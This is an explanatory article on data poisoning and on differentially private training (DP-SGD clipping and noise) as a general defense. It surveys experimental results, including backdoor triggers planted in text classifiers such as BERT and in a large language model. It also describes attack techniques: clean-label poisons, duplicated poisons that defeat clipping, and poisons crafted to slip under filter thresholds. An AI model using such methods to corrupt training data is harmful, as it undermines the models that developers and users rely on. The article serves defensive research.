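# Robust and differentially private training as general defenses against data poisoning, and what can be proved about them

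## What data poisoning is and what makes a defense agnostic

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through its training data. The attacker changes some of the training examples, or adds new ones, so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. Each changed or added example is called a poison, and k is the number of poisons.

The obvious defense is to find the poisoned examples and remove them. Another approach is to keep the dataset as it is and change the training procedure so that no small set of examples can change the model much. Some of these procedures come from differential privacy, a mathematical framework for protecting the people whose records make up a dataset, and are backed by a proof. Most of the others are supported only by test results.

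To see why a few bad examples can matter at all, it helps to know how training works. A model contains adjustable numbers, its parameters θ. For a training example with input $x_i$ and correct answer (its label) $y_i$, a loss function $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the model's output $f_\theta(x_i)$ is from the label. The gradient of the loss points in the direction in which the loss grows fastest, so gradient descent steps the opposite way, averaging over the m training examples:

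$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \cdot \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \nabla \mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x_i), y_i)$$

The learning rate η scales the step. In practice each step usually uses a small random batch of examples instead of the whole dataset, but the average of the examples' gradients still determines the step. The formula doesn't limit the length of a gradient, so in a batch of 100, a single example whose gradient is a hundred times as long as the typical one affects the average more than the other 99 combined.

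### The attacks and the attacker

*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), a survey of more than 100 papers on poisoning, illustrates the three main kinds of attack with one classifier that distinguishes stop signs from speed limit signs.

In an indiscriminate attack, also called an "untargeted" or "availability" attack, the attacker tries to make the classifier less accurate overall. The poisons rotate the boundary between the two classes, so the model reads all sorts of stop signs as speed limits. A targeted attack leaves the boundary mostly where it was, except around one particular stop sign, which the model now reads as a speed limit. In a backdoor attack, the attacker puts a trigger, such as a small sticker, on some training images and labels them as speed limits. The model learns to connect the sticker with the label, so it misreads any stop sign that carries the sticker but reads the rest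 correctly.

A developer can usually notice an indiscriminate attack because it lowers the model's accuracy. The other two kinds leave overall accuracy intact. Indiscriminate attacks have also had mixed success against large neural networks. Those that work on deep networks alter a large share of the training set, and *Wild Patterns Reloaded* leaves open whether such attacks can do serious damage in practical settings.

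A poisoned example can also have a correct label. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) sorts attacks by whether the attacker alters the label, the input, or both. An attack that alters only the input is called a clean-label attack. One method is to adjust the pixels of a correctly labeled picture until the network's internal representation of it is close to that of the target. The adjustments are slight, so a person who checks the dataset sees an ordinary picture with the right label.

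*On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2020) makes the usual assumptions about what the attacker can do and know. The attacker prepares poisoned examples in advance and mixes them into the training data, either before training starts or when the developer updates an existing model. The attacker chooses how many to add and when, but cannot change the parameters or the training code, and so influences the gradients only through the examples. The paper also assumes that the attacker knows the data, the model and the learning algorithm, at least in part. Few real attackers know that much, but a defense that works against a well-informed attacker should also work against an ignorant one. The well-informed attacker may also know which defense is in use and design the poisons around it, which makes the attack adaptive.

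An attacker could plausibly control k examples, because developers scrape training data from the web or buy it from vendors and cannot inspect all of it. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (NIST 2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology notes that someone with little money could control a fraction of the public datasets in use. It also lists a case in which similar but not identical samples from one ransomware family, submitted to the malware-scanning service VirusTotal, led to misclassification.

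Attacks on the training code fall outside this threat model, and robust training does little to stop them. NIST describes one in which the attacker tampers with the random numbers used in training. A defense that works by adding random noise would offer very little protection against an attacker who can choose that noise.

### Filtering, repair and robust training

*Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras et al., 2020) divides defenses into methods that detect poisoning, methods that repair a poisoned model, and training methods that keep the poison from taking effect. Filtering belongs to the first group. It rests on the argument that poisoned examples must differ from ordinary ones to affect training, so they should stand out.

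A defender who filters out poisoned examples has to decide in advance how they will stand out. RONI, an early filter by Nelson and colleagues, is designed to catch examples that lower accuracy. The defender adds each candidate example to the training set and discards it if the model's accuracy falls. But a targeted poison can make the model misread one stop sign among ten thousand test images without noticeably lowering accuracy, and Hong and colleagues point to a targeted attack that RONI failed to stop. An extended version, tRONI, checks whether the model misclassifies the attacker's targets, which helps only a defender who already knows what they are. The defender also needs labeled examples to measure accuracy on, and the measurement means little if the attacker has tampered with them too.

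Some other filters assume that poisoned examples lie far from the center of their class, and discard examples that do. Koh and colleagues evaded such filters by placing their poisons close together, so that they no longer looked like outliers. More fundamentally, NIST reports a result that backdoors are indistinguishable from naturally occurring features of the data without further assumptions about the attack. For example, one can't tell from the images alone whether a sticker that appears only on speed-limit signs is an attacker's trigger or something the local road department routinely adds.

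Repair starts from the trained model. The defender may try to reconstruct the trigger, remove neurons that stay inactive on clean inputs, or train further on clean data. Removing neurons alone can badly hurt accuracy, and further training needs clean data, ideally a lot of it. Trigger reconstruction doesn't work against indiscriminate and targeted attacks, which have no trigger.

Robust training is any training procedure altered so that the model performs well even if some examples are poisoned. The defender must control training but, according to *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, doesn't need a separate set of clean examples. Methods include adding noise during training, blending several images together, taking a vote among models trained on different parts of the data, and training against simulated poisons. The line between robust training and filtering is unclear, since the same survey classifies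 RONI as robust training while NIST classifies it as a filter. With the core methods, the defender never has to decide which examples are poisoned. The drawback is that a procedure that limits the effect of a few poisons also limits what the model can learn from a few rare but honest examples.

Researchers have tested most defenses narrowly, which strengthens the case for a general one. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* counts around fifty defenses tested against backdoors with a simple patch as the trigger, and eleven tested against triggers that look like a natural part of the scene, such as sunglasses on a face. Only about one defense in six had been tested against more than one kind of trigger.

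### What "agnostic" means

Hong and colleagues make the strongest claim to generality. They used DP optimizers, which are versions of gradient descent built for differential privacy. The best known is DP-SGD, which clips each example's gradient to a maximum length and adds random noise to the sum. They call these optimizers "generic mechanisms agnostic to the dataset and model used by a defender", and say they are also agnostic to the technique used to make the poisons. They support this by comparing DP optimizers, which they say require no knowledge of the training data, model, learning algorithm or targets, with five earlier filters. All five filters require knowledge of the training data, three also require knowledge of the model and learning algorithm, and tRONI requires knowledge of the targets.

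The claim contains three separate properties:

- A defense is data-agnostic if the defender can run it without knowing the dataset's properties, such as what clean examples look like or which of them to trust.
- It is model-agnostic if the defender can run it without knowing the model's architecture.
- It is attack-agnostic if the defender can run it without knowing, or guessing, what the attacker wants and how the attacker makes the poisons.

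All three concern what the defender has to know, not how well the defense works, so even a defense that does nothing would be agnostic. They also hold only within some range. For example, DP-SGD can be used with any architecture, provided that the model is trained by gradient descent.

Real methods don't fit these definitions perfectly. DP-SGD's mechanism is data-agnostic and model-agnostic, but its two settings are not. These are the clipping norm C, which is the maximum length allowed for one example's gradient, and the noise multiplier σ, which is the size of the noise relative to C. Hong and colleagues tried five clipping norms between 0.1 and 8, guided by the median size of the updates they observed during training, as the inventors of DP-SGD recommend. A different dataset or model would have given a different range.

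This is a mild dependence, to be fair. Anyone can measure a median, and a handful of poisons will hardly shift it. The next step in their experiment is harder to square with the claim. They looked for the clipping norm that gave the best resistance, settled on 4.0, which had done best against randomly flipped labels, and only then varied the noise. A defender who hasn't yet seen the attack cannot choose that way. (There is a technical catch as well: if the developer picks C by looking at the training data, the data influence the model by a route that the privacy proof for a fixed C does not cover.)

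Data augmentation is a different kind of borderline case. In CutMix, the developer cuts a patch out of one training image and pastes it into another. This requires no knowledge of the particular dataset and works with any image classifier. But it needs a grid of pixels, so it has no direct counterpart for a table of medical records. CutMix is therefore best described as data-agnostic only among image datasets. The related method mixup applies more widely because it blends two whole examples and their labels, which makes sense for any numerical input.

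In adversarial training, the developer deliberately poisons the training data using a known attack and trains the model to give correct answers anyway. This method might suit any dataset and any network, but it is not attack-agnostic, because the developer has to pick an attack to simulate. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* lists a method of this kind, by Geiping and colleagues, among the few defenses that handle several sorts of poisoning. That finding covers only the attacks they tried, and only testing can show whether the method also protects against an attack that nobody simulated.

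### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is attack-agnostic in a stricter sense, which comes straight from its definition. Take two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and a training algorithm M that involves some randomness, so that running it twice on the same data can produce two different models. The algorithm satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair of datasets and every set S of possible outcomes,

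$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \cdot \Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

Changing one record can raise the probability of any outcome to at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times its original value, plus a small allowance δ. The parameter ε is called the privacy budget, and a smaller budget means a stronger guarantee. When δ is zero, the guarantee is called pure differential privacy.

The guarantee applies to poisoning because S can be any set of models, including the ones an attacker wants. Let S be the set of all models that misread one particular stop sign, and suppose training on clean data produces such a model 1% of the time. With ε = 1 and a tiny δ, an attacker who controls one record can raise that to at most about 2.7%, whatever the record contains. With ε = 8, the multiplier is nearly 3,000, so the bound is far above 100% and rules nothing out. Budgets of that size and larger are used in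 practice. According to NIST, the US Census Bureau used ε = 19.61 for its 2020 release. If the attacker controls k records, a weaker guarantee called group privacy applies, and it loosens quickly as k grows.

In the formula, the parameter δ is added to the bound for every outcome, so an outcome that could never happen without the record can happen with it, at a probability of up to δ. *Scalable Private Learning with PATE* (2018) describes δ as the probability that the guarantee may not hold, which is a convenient simplification.

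An equivalent reading comes from *An information theorist’s tour of differential privacy* (2025). Imagine someone who sees the trained model and has to guess which of the two datasets produced it. This person can err by false alarm (probability $P_{FA}$) or by missed detection (probability $P_{MD}$), and differential privacy forces

$$e^{\varepsilon} P_{FA} + P_{MD} \ge 1 - \delta$$

With ε = 1 and a negligible δ, someone who uses the model to guess whether a particular record was in the training data, and who allows 5% false alarms, must miss at least 86% of the cases where it was. Because one record has so little effect on the model, an attacker who controls only one record can't do much.

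The guarantee also depends on what it means for datasets to "differ in one record". *How to DP-fy ML* (2023) distinguishes adding or removing a record, blanking it out, and replacing it with another. It notes that for the same ε the guarantee for replacement is about twice as strong as the other two, because a replacement amounts to one removal and one addition. If the developer has stated ε for adding and removing, an attacker who overwrites an existing example therefore uses about twice as much of the privacy budget as one who inserts a new example. The unit of protection can vary too. *A General Approach to Adding Differential Privacy to Iterative Training Procedures* (2018) separates privacy for single examples from privacy for users, where a neighboring dataset lacks everything that one user contributed. If an attacker uploads 200 photos from one account, they count as 200 changes under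 example-level privacy but as one change under user-level privacy.

### Tests, conditional guarantees and certificates

Most evidence about defenses against poisoning is empirical. Researchers pick some attacks, run them with and without the defense, and compare the results. This evidence can be strong, but it doesn't cover attacks that nobody ran. NIST warns that many defenses evaluated this way may fall to new techniques. The most demanding test available is an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the defense. For example, an attacker who knows a filter's threshold can keep every poisoned sample just below it. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* found that adaptive attacks existed for only a few defenses and tended to break the same ones repeatedly.

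Some methods come with a proof that holds under assumptions about the data or the attack. One example is the algorithm behind the indistinguishability result above. If the backdoor creates the strongest feature in the data, the defender can find and remove the examples that carry it. The proof does not cover attacks whose trigger is too faint to create the strongest feature.

Goldblum and colleagues describe a certificate as a proof that comes with each prediction and shows that the prediction would have been the same had an attacker modified some amount of the training data. If that amount is R examples, R is the certified radius. The proof covers every attack that modifies up to R examples, including attacks nobody has invented yet. It doesn't cover attacks that modify more than R examples, and it doesn't show that the prediction is correct.

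Like a certificate, differential privacy covers every possible poison and assumes nothing about the data. But it limits the probability of an outcome, and that limit can be too loose to be meaningful. The same algorithm can therefore be a provable defense at one setting and an empirical one at another. Hong and colleagues explicitly took the empirical approach, looking for settings that resist poisoning with little loss of accuracy, regardless of how much privacy they provide.

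A defense without a proof might still withstand every attack. Proving that no defense of a given kind can work requires a separate theorem, such as the one NIST cites for attacks on a whole subpopulation of inputs. For most robust training, nobody has proved either that it works or that it can't. Even where differential privacy provides a bound, Goldblum and colleagues noted a massive gap between the worst case it allows and the damage seen in experiments. They could not tell whether the attacks were too weak or the bounds too pessimistic.

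## How clipping and noise limit a poisoned example

*Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016) introduced the usual version of DP-SGD to stop models from exposing private information in their training data. Its clipping and noise also limit how much a poisoned example can affect the model, and a short calculation gives a rough estimate of that limit.

### One step of DP-SGD

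Suppose the training set has N examples. Each step draws a random batch that includes each example with probability B/N, so a batch holds B examples on average. A poisoned example therefore appears about once per epoch (one pass through the data).

The algorithm then computes a separate gradient for each example in the batch:

$$g_i = \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x_i), y_i)$$

Computing a separate gradient for each training example does not limit a poisoned example by itself, but it lets the next step, clipping, act on that example's gradient individually. It takes more computation than ordinary training, which needs only the average gradient.

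Next comes clipping. Writing ‖g‖ for the length of a gradient, the algorithm replaces each one with

$$\bar{g}_i = \frac{g_i}{\max(1, \|g_i\|/C)}$$

Clipping shrinks any gradient longer than the clipping norm C to length C, keeping its direction, and leaves shorter gradients unchanged. A poisoned example can still push the model in whatever direction the attacker wants, but its clipped gradient has length at most C in any one step.

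The algorithm adds up the clipped gradients, adds noise to the sum and divides by B:

$$\tilde{g} = \frac{1}{B}\Big(\sum_i \bar{g}_i + Z\Big), \qquad Z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 C^2 I)$$

Z contains independent Gaussian noise for each parameter, with standard deviation σC, so the noise along any single direction also has standard deviation σC. At σ = 1, the noise in the poisoned example's direction is therefore typically about as large as the biggest push that example can give. Halving C halves both, so their ratio depends only on σ.

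Finally, the model takes a step against the noisy average, $\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\tilde{g}$, and the noise stays in the parameters.

The noise can be much larger than the gradients because it is added in every direction at once. In a model with a million parameters and σ = 1, the noise vector is about 1,000C long, while a hundred clipped gradients add up to 100C at most. Training still works because the noise largely cancels over many steps while the useful gradients accumulate, but the resulting model is worse than one trained without noise. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a language model pretrained with DP-SGD that performs about as well as non-private models from roughly five years earlier.

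Papers also differ on where the noise goes, so values of σ aren't always comparable. Abadi and colleagues add it to the sum, as does *Beyond Membership* (2025). *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (2025) measures the noise on the average and calls this the noise-batch ratio. With 100 examples in a batch, the same noise is 100 times smaller by that measure. The pseudo-code in Hong and colleagues leaves out the factor C.

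### Why each gradient has to be clipped separately

Developers often clip gradients in ordinary training too, but they usually clip the average, which offers little protection against a poisoned example. Suppose 99 clean gradients of length 1 point the same way and one poisoned gradient of length 200 points the opposite way. The average is (99 − 200)/100 = −1.01, so the model moves in the poisoned gradient's direction, and clipping the average to length 1 only changes it to −1. Clipping each gradient to length 1 before averaging gives (99 − 1)/100 = 0.98, close to the 1 that the clean gradients alone would give.

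Nobile and Grohs (2026), in *Robust and Fast Training via Per-Sample Clipping*, compared clipping each sample's gradient with rescaling the batch average when extreme gradients arise by chance. They minimized a simple function of ten variables using batches of 64 and random noise that often took very large values. As extreme values became more common, methods that rescaled the average slowed significantly, while per-sample clipping stayed stable. They also proved that their method converges at the best possible rate, even when the gradients have infinite variance.

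The proof assumes that every sample comes independently from the same distribution, and an attacker breaks that assumption. The method's clipping limit also rises with a sample's position in the batch, whereas DP-SGD applies the same limit to every sample. In the experiment, the 64th sample's gradient could be 64 times as long as the first's, so a poisoned example late in the batch might not be clipped at all.

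*Private Gradient Descent for Linear Regression* (2024) cites a result by Song and colleagues that, for linear regression, clipping each gradient amounts to training with the Huber loss, an older tool from statistics. This loss grows with the square of the error for small errors but only linearly for large ones. A point's pull on the fitted line therefore stops growing beyond a certain distance, whereas under the squared loss it keeps growing in proportion to the distance.

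Clipping doesn't reduce a poisoned example's influence to zero. *Optimized Gradient Clipping for Noisy Label Learning* (2024) reports an earlier finding that clipping parameter gradients doesn't effectively counter wrong labels, because outliers keep some influence. The proposed remedy is to clip the gradient with respect to the model's predicted probabilities. This makes the loss nearly flat for badly misfitted examples, so they have almost no influence on training.

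*Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea, 2020) explains that in logistic regression, an attacker can normally halve the number of poisons needed by doubling the length of each poison's gradient. Clipping also removes this trade-off once the gradient's length reaches C. The paper's attack therefore relies on direction. It finds the direction in which the clean data vary least, places a poison there and inserts k copies of it. Even a small push stands out in that direction, so the attack can succeed with shorter gradients that clipping affects less.

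### What poisoned gradients look like

Clipping only helps if poisons have long gradients. Hong and colleagues tested whether they do on FashionMNIST, a dataset of small grayscale pictures of clothing. They compared the average gradient of the poisons over each epoch with that of the clean examples, in both length and direction. They compared directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for gradients that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones.

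The first experiment trained a linear model from scratch on 10,800 clean pictures of dresses and coats plus 100 poisons, which were pictures of dresses overlaid with pictures of coats and labeled as dresses. It also used the same 100 poisons to retrain a small neural network that had already been trained on all ten types of clothing. In both cases the poisons had longer gradients than the clean examples, and the cosine similarity between the two groups' gradients was below zero, so they pushed the model in opposing directions. The difference in length was greater in retraining because the network had already learned the clean pictures, which made the gradients of those pictures short. The pattern was clearer with stronger overlays.

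To imitate a backdoor in the second experiment, Hong and colleagues put a white square in the corner of 1% of the training pictures, labeled these as coats and retrained the network. The poisons' gradients again differed sharply in length from those of clean examples in the early epochs, but the difference faded, and by the end the cosine similarity was close to zero. They attribute this to the network learning the square as a new feature that conflicted little with what it had already learned. If so, clipping would be most useful early in training, before the network has learned the backdoor.

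These poisons were made for the experiment and tested on one easy dataset. Hong and colleagues also list nine published attacks with the gradient differences they expect from each, but they infer most of these differences from how the attack works.

*BackdoorBench* (2024) measured gradients on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small color photographs, under an attack that blends a faint trigger into the whole picture. At every poisoning rate and trigger strength tested, the poisons' gradients were much longer than the clean ones, especially early in training. They also pointed in more similar directions, probably because every poison pushes the model toward the same class while clean pictures push it toward ten different ones. When only 0.1% of the data was poisoned, the poisons' combined gradient was too weak to dominate the updates.

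*Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) found that the gradients of effective targeted poisons move away from those of their own class and toward the target's. After a few epochs, they also become very different from each other. This affects how much a given number of poisons can do, because gradients that point in different directions have a smaller sum. Ten gradients clipped to norm C add up to 10C if they all point the same way, but only about 3.2C if they are perpendicular to each other.

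### Gradient shaping

Hong and colleagues concluded from their measurements that defenses in general should reduce the differences in length and direction between poisoned and clean gradients before the gradients update the model. They call this requirement gradient shaping. Removing outliers meets it if the defender can find them, while DP-SGD is meant to meet it without the need to find them.

In *Mitigating Data Poisoning in Text Classification with Differential Privacy* (2021), Xu, Wang and colleagues applied the idea to text. In one of their attacks, the trigger is a phrase added to the start of a movie review. They argue that a strong link between an odd phrase and a label is unexpected, so it produces large gradients, and that clipping shortens these gradients while noise changes their direction. They acknowledge that DP-SGD treats clean examples the same way, so their defense assumes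 that it affects poisoned examples more.

Poisoned and clean gradients became more alike in one of Hong and colleagues' tests, which covered a single target. They retrained a model on Purchase-100, a dataset of shopping records, with one targeted poison. Under ordinary training, the poison's gradient was on average 7.46 times as long as a clean one. With clipping at C = 4 and noise at σ = 0.1, the ratio fell to 1.14, the gradient direction fluctuated less from epoch to epoch, and the attack failed.

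Clipping doesn't always have this effect. When Hong and colleagues added poisons with randomly flipped labels, equal in number to 40% of the clean examples, clipping at C = 4 only reduced the ratio from 2.53 to 2.22. Against a stronger indiscriminate attack by Steinhardt and colleagues, the ratio rose from 2.50 to 3.65. The 4,320 poisons in that attack were copies of just three images. Identical examples have identical gradients, so clipping limits the gradient of each copy, but thousands of them still push in the same direction.

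In the standard algorithm, the noise is a single random vector, averaging zero, that is added to the sum of the clipped gradients. It makes each training run unpredictable, so a small push from a poisoned example is hard to distinguish from the random variation. It doesn't turn the poison's gradient toward the clean ones, and the poison's average push over many runs stays the same, so it is a little misleading to say that noise corrects direction.

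### How many poisons it takes to undo clipping

In the Purchase-100 test, a poison's gradient was 7.46 times as long as a typical clean gradient. If the typical clean gradient has length 1 and the batch has 100 examples, the poison contributes 7.46/100 = 0.0746 to the average without clipping. Clipping to length C = 1 reduces its contribution to 0.01, the same as that of a typical clean example.

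Eight poisons whose gradients point the same way contribute 0.08, which is more than the single poison did before clipping. They don't have to be in the same batch, because their effects add up over the steps of an epoch if their gradients keep pointing the same way. With clipping, the attacker therefore needs eight poisons instead of one, which is a modest obstacle for someone who can upload pictures freely.

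The effect of clipping also depends on C. At C = 8 the poison's gradient in this example is under the limit, so clipping doesn't change it. At C = 0.1 clipping shortens the clean gradients as well, and every gradient ends up with length 0.1. The poison then counts exactly as much as a clean example, and lowering C further doesn't reduce its relative weight.

### The poisons' push against the noise

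Noise is harder to overcome, and the same kind of arithmetic shows by how much. Suppose k poisons all push in one direction with the full length C whenever they appear. Over E epochs each appears about E times, and each appearance moves the average gradient by C/B. Leaving out the learning rate, which scales everything equally, their total push is

$$\text{push} = \frac{kEC}{B}$$

Training takes T = EN/B steps, and each step adds noise with standard deviation σC/B along that direction. Independent noise partly cancels, so it grows only with the square root of the number of steps:

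$$\text{noise} = \frac{\sigma C}{B}\sqrt{\frac{EN}{B}}$$

Dividing the first by the second gives

$$\frac{\text{push}}{\text{noise}} = \frac{k}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{EB}{N}}$$

C cancels out of the ratio. For N = 50,000, B = 100 and E = 50, which match Hong and colleagues' retraining on CIFAR-10, the ratio is about 0.32k/σ. One poison makes 50 pushes, while 25,000 rounds of noise add up to the equivalent of about 158σ pushes.

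| Noise multiplier σ | 1 poison | 10 poisons | 100 poisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 3.2 | 32 |
| 0.1 | 3.2 | 32 | 320 |
| 0.01 | 32 | 320 | 3,200 |

A ratio of 0.32 means that the poison shifts the outcome by about a third of the noise's standard deviation. Someone who saw the model's final position along that direction and guessed whether the poison had been in the training data would be right about 56% of the time, barely better than chance. With ten poisons, they would be right about 94% of the time. At σ = 1, then, the noise hides one poison but not ten. At σ = 0.01 it doesn't hide even one, so any protection has to come mainly from clipping.

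Longer training helps the attacker, because the push grows with E and the noise only with √E. Larger batches also help if σ stays the same, because training takes fewer steps and so adds noise fewer times. Sander, Stock and Sablayrolles (2022), in *TAN Without a Burn*, derive the same ratio for a single example, apart from a factor of √2. Their ImageNet runs used σ = 2.5, batches of 16,384 and 72,000 steps, which is nearly a thousand epochs over 1.2 million photographs. The formula above then gives about 1.5 for one poison, so a single example is much less well hidden than in the CIFAR-10 case, even though σ was only 1 there.

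The formula also explains how a model can learn despite so much noise. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training pictures of each class, and if their gradients all pointed in the same direction, the ratio at σ = 1 would be about 1,600. Real gradients are much less aligned, but a feature shared by thousands of examples still produces a signal well above the noise. So does a backdoor planted with enough records. In a test on a three-billion-parameter model, *Amulet* (2025) found that DP-SGD suppressed a backdoor planted with 67 records, but that its limit on individual influence did not constrain one planted with 3,367.

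### What the calculation leaves out

The formula assumes that the poisons' gradients always point in the same direction, that they always have the full length C, and that nothing else in training responds to them. These are simplifications, and the first two mostly overstate the attacker's strength. Gradients change direction as the model changes, and those of the targeted poisons described above diverge from each other. Once a model has learned a trigger, the poisons' gradients can also become shorter than C, as the fading differences on FashionMNIST suggest.

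The third assumption is harder to judge. Clean examples often undo some of the poisons' effect, along with some of the noise. But a small early push might change the course of later training, and a very small one can be enough to misclassify an input that is already close to the boundary between two classes. So whether the ratio is above or below 1 doesn't determine whether the attack succeeds.

The formula also looks only at the total, whereas a proof of privacy has to consider someone who can see every step. Bu, Dong and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Learning with Gaussian Differential Privacy*, express privacy as a number μ. Telling whether one example was in the data is then at least as hard as telling apart two bell curves of standard deviation 1 whose centers are μ apart. For DP-SGD with many steps they obtain approximately

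$$\mu = \frac{B}{N}\sqrt{T\left(e^{1/\sigma^2} - 1\right)}$$

When σ is large, μ is almost the same as the push-to-noise ratio for one poison. In the CIFAR-10 case, the two are still close at σ = 1, where μ is 0.41 and the ratio is 0.32. At σ = 0.5, μ is 2.3 and the ratio is 0.63, and μ rises very steeply at lower σ. Sander and colleagues found that the ratio tracks the privacy budget only when σ is above about 2. With less noise, individual steps start to reveal that the example was in the training data. At σ = 0.1, a poison's full push in the one step where it appears is ten times the noise in that step, however much noise the other steps add.

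## What tests of private training against known attacks found

In 2020, Hong and colleagues ran the first systematic tests of DP-SGD as a defense against poisoning. They trained small models on three datasets and varied the clipping norm C and the noise multiplier σ separately, without calculating a privacy budget. Later researchers tested private training against backdoors, on text, and eventually on a language model with three billion parameters. Private training usually stopped a few poisoned examples and often failed against many, but the number it could withstand ranged from one to several hundred, depending on the test.

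### Attacks on overall accuracy

Hong and colleagues tested indiscriminate attacks on the linear model that distinguishes dresses from coats, using 10,800 clean training pictures. They added as many as 4,320 poisons, or 40% of the number of clean pictures. They measured the damage by relative accuracy drop, the accuracy lost to poisoning divided by the accuracy of a model trained on clean data.

The simpler of the two attacks adds pictures with randomly flipped labels. At 40% poison, it caused a relative drop of 0.028 in an undefended model, and clipping at C = 4 reduced this to 0.011. Adding noise as well made the drop larger than with clipping alone.

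Clipping gave a real but small improvement because the attack was weak. The model classified about 80% of the 2,000 test pictures correctly, so clipping prevented about 30 errors.

The other attack, by Steinhardt and colleagues, uses optimization to find the poisons that most harm a linear model. It caused a relative drop of 0.178. In private training, clipping norms between 4 and 8 didn't reduce this drop, a norm of 2 increased it to 0.217, and noise made no difference.

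This happens because the poisons are copies of just three images, with 3,970 copies of one coat and 350 of two dresses. The model fits these copies first and then adjusts only slightly to the clean pictures. During training it classified over 90% of the poisons the way the attacker had labeled them, but less than 80% of the clean pictures correctly. With randomly flipped labels the pattern was reversed, and the model agreed with fewer than 30% of the poisoned labels, because those poisons are spread out among clean pictures that contradict them.

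Hong and colleagues call the Steinhardt attack "unrealistic" because its poisons look nothing like ordinary data and exploit a weakness of linear models. This criticism is partly fair, since a developer who searched for duplicates would find the copies at once. But DP-SGD is appealing because the developer doesn't have to inspect the data, and an attacker who expected a duplicate check could alter each copy slightly. Hong and colleagues didn't test whether the attack would still work after that change. The attack at least shows that clipping and noise don't work against every poison.

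### One poison, then several

The targeted attack in these tests comes from Shafahi and colleagues and uses the clean-label method described earlier, in which the attacker makes a correctly labeled example look like the target to the model. The attacker knows the model and its parameters.

Hong and colleagues trained each model on clean data for 100 epochs and then retrained it for 50 epochs with the poison mixed in. They had up to 100 candidate poisons for each target. The scoring favored the attacker, because the attack counted as a success if any one of these poisons made the model misclassify the target after any epoch without much harm to overall accuracy.

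On Purchase-100, a dataset of shopping records, a single poison worked against 46.58% of the targets (34 of 73) when the model had no defense. Clipping at C = 0.1 reduced this to 9.33% and lowered the model's accuracy by less than a tenth. On FashionMNIST, clipping at C = 1 limited the attack's success rate to 1.33% and lowered accuracy by 4%. The attack never succeeded there at C = 2 with σ = 0.8.

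CIFAR-10 was harder to defend. Clipping at C = 0.1 reduced the attack success rate from 50% to 21%, but the model lost 48% of its accuracy. With noise at σ = 0.4, Hong and colleagues reached the same 21%, and the model lost only 15%. Noise doesn't help a model learn, so the smaller loss of accuracy probably came from a looser clipping norm that the noise made possible.

Clipping alone doesn't stop an attacker who can use several poisons. As Hong and colleagues lowered the clipping norm C from 8 to 0.1 on Purchase-100, the average number of poisons that a successful attack needed rose from 1.08 to 5.43, but the attack still succeeded against more than 94% of the targets at every setting. The increase is of the same order as the eight poisons in the rough calculation above. Lowering C reduced the model's accuracy by only about 1%.

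Enough noise did stop most or all attacks, but the models lost most of their accuracy. With σ = 0.4, the success rate against the linear model fell to 7.14%, successful attacks needed 27.5 poisons on average, and the model lost 75% of its accuracy. A small neural network at σ = 1 resisted every attack but lost 61% of its accuracy. By the push-to-noise formula, a single poison's push at σ = 0.4 would still be nearly twice as large as the noise in this setup, so a successful attack seems to need much more than a push that exceeds the noise.

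Hong and colleagues blame the loss of accuracy on the noise staying the same size throughout training, while the clean gradients shrink as the model learns. They suggest scaling the noise to the average gradient length in the previous epoch. This would take more computation and give up the privacy guarantee, and they left it for future work.

Many developers can't afford to train a large model privately from scratch, so the tests also covered using DP-SGD for only part of the training. Starting from an ordinary model for Purchase-100 and retraining it privately (C = 4, σ = 0.01) reduced the success rate of a single poison from 46.58% to 17.81%. Training the original model privately and retraining it without any defense worked just as well, with a single poison succeeding against 16.67% of the targets.

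With several poisons, private retraining limited the attack's success rate to 61.64%. The attack always succeeded against the privately trained starting model, though it needed 3.47 poisons on average instead of 1.79. Hong and colleagues suspect that private training makes a model more confident about inputs near the boundary between classes, so a poison needs a stronger effect to change the answer. Their evidence for this comes from a toy dataset of points in a plane, so it is only suggestive.

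### Backdoors in text

Hong and colleagues measured the gradients of backdoor poisons but did not test their defense against a backdoor. In 2021, Xu and colleagues tested private training against backdoors in text models. They used three datasets: movie reviews from IMDb, short factual questions from TREC, and descriptions of Wikipedia entries from DBPedia. They trained three models on each dataset, which gave nine attack settings. The models ranged from a simple one that averages word representations to BERT, a language model with 109 million parameters.

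The attacker put the phrase "differential privacy" in front of 100 of the 25,000 training reviews, 25 of the 5,452 questions and 500 of the 560,000 Wikipedia entries, and gave these texts the wrong label. Xu and colleagues measured the attack's success as the share of test texts with this trigger phrase that the model misclassified in the attacker's favor, minus the share it misclassified even without the trigger.

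In six of the nine settings, private training brought the attack's success rate below 5% while accuracy fell by less than 5%. The exceptions were the three models trained on TREC. Xu and colleagues think this may be because TREC questions average only 11 words, so a two-word trigger makes up a large part of the text.

The paper's best result was for a convolutional network on the Wikipedia entries, where the attack's success rate fell from 94.9% to 0.8% and accuracy fell by half a percentage point. The paper attributes this to a clipping norm of 10⁻⁴, but its appendix reports a success rate of 98.8% at that norm and 0.2% at 10⁻⁵.

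The attack's success rate fell just as abruptly in other settings. With BERT on movie reviews, it was 90.8% with noise at σ = 0.005 and 4.3% at σ = 0.01. On Wikipedia entries, the same increase in noise reduced it from 99.2% to zero. Accuracy on clean texts hardly changed in either case, so a developer who has never seen the attack can't tell from accuracy whether the noise is strong enough.

When Xu and colleagues combined clipping and noise on BERT, the attack still succeeded 33.9% of the time on movie reviews, 44.5% on Wikipedia entries and 30.8% on questions. They wanted to show that clipping and noise do more together than separately, so they picked settings where either one alone left the success rate at 50% or more. On reviews and Wikipedia entries, slightly stronger noise alone would have worked far better than the combination they tested.

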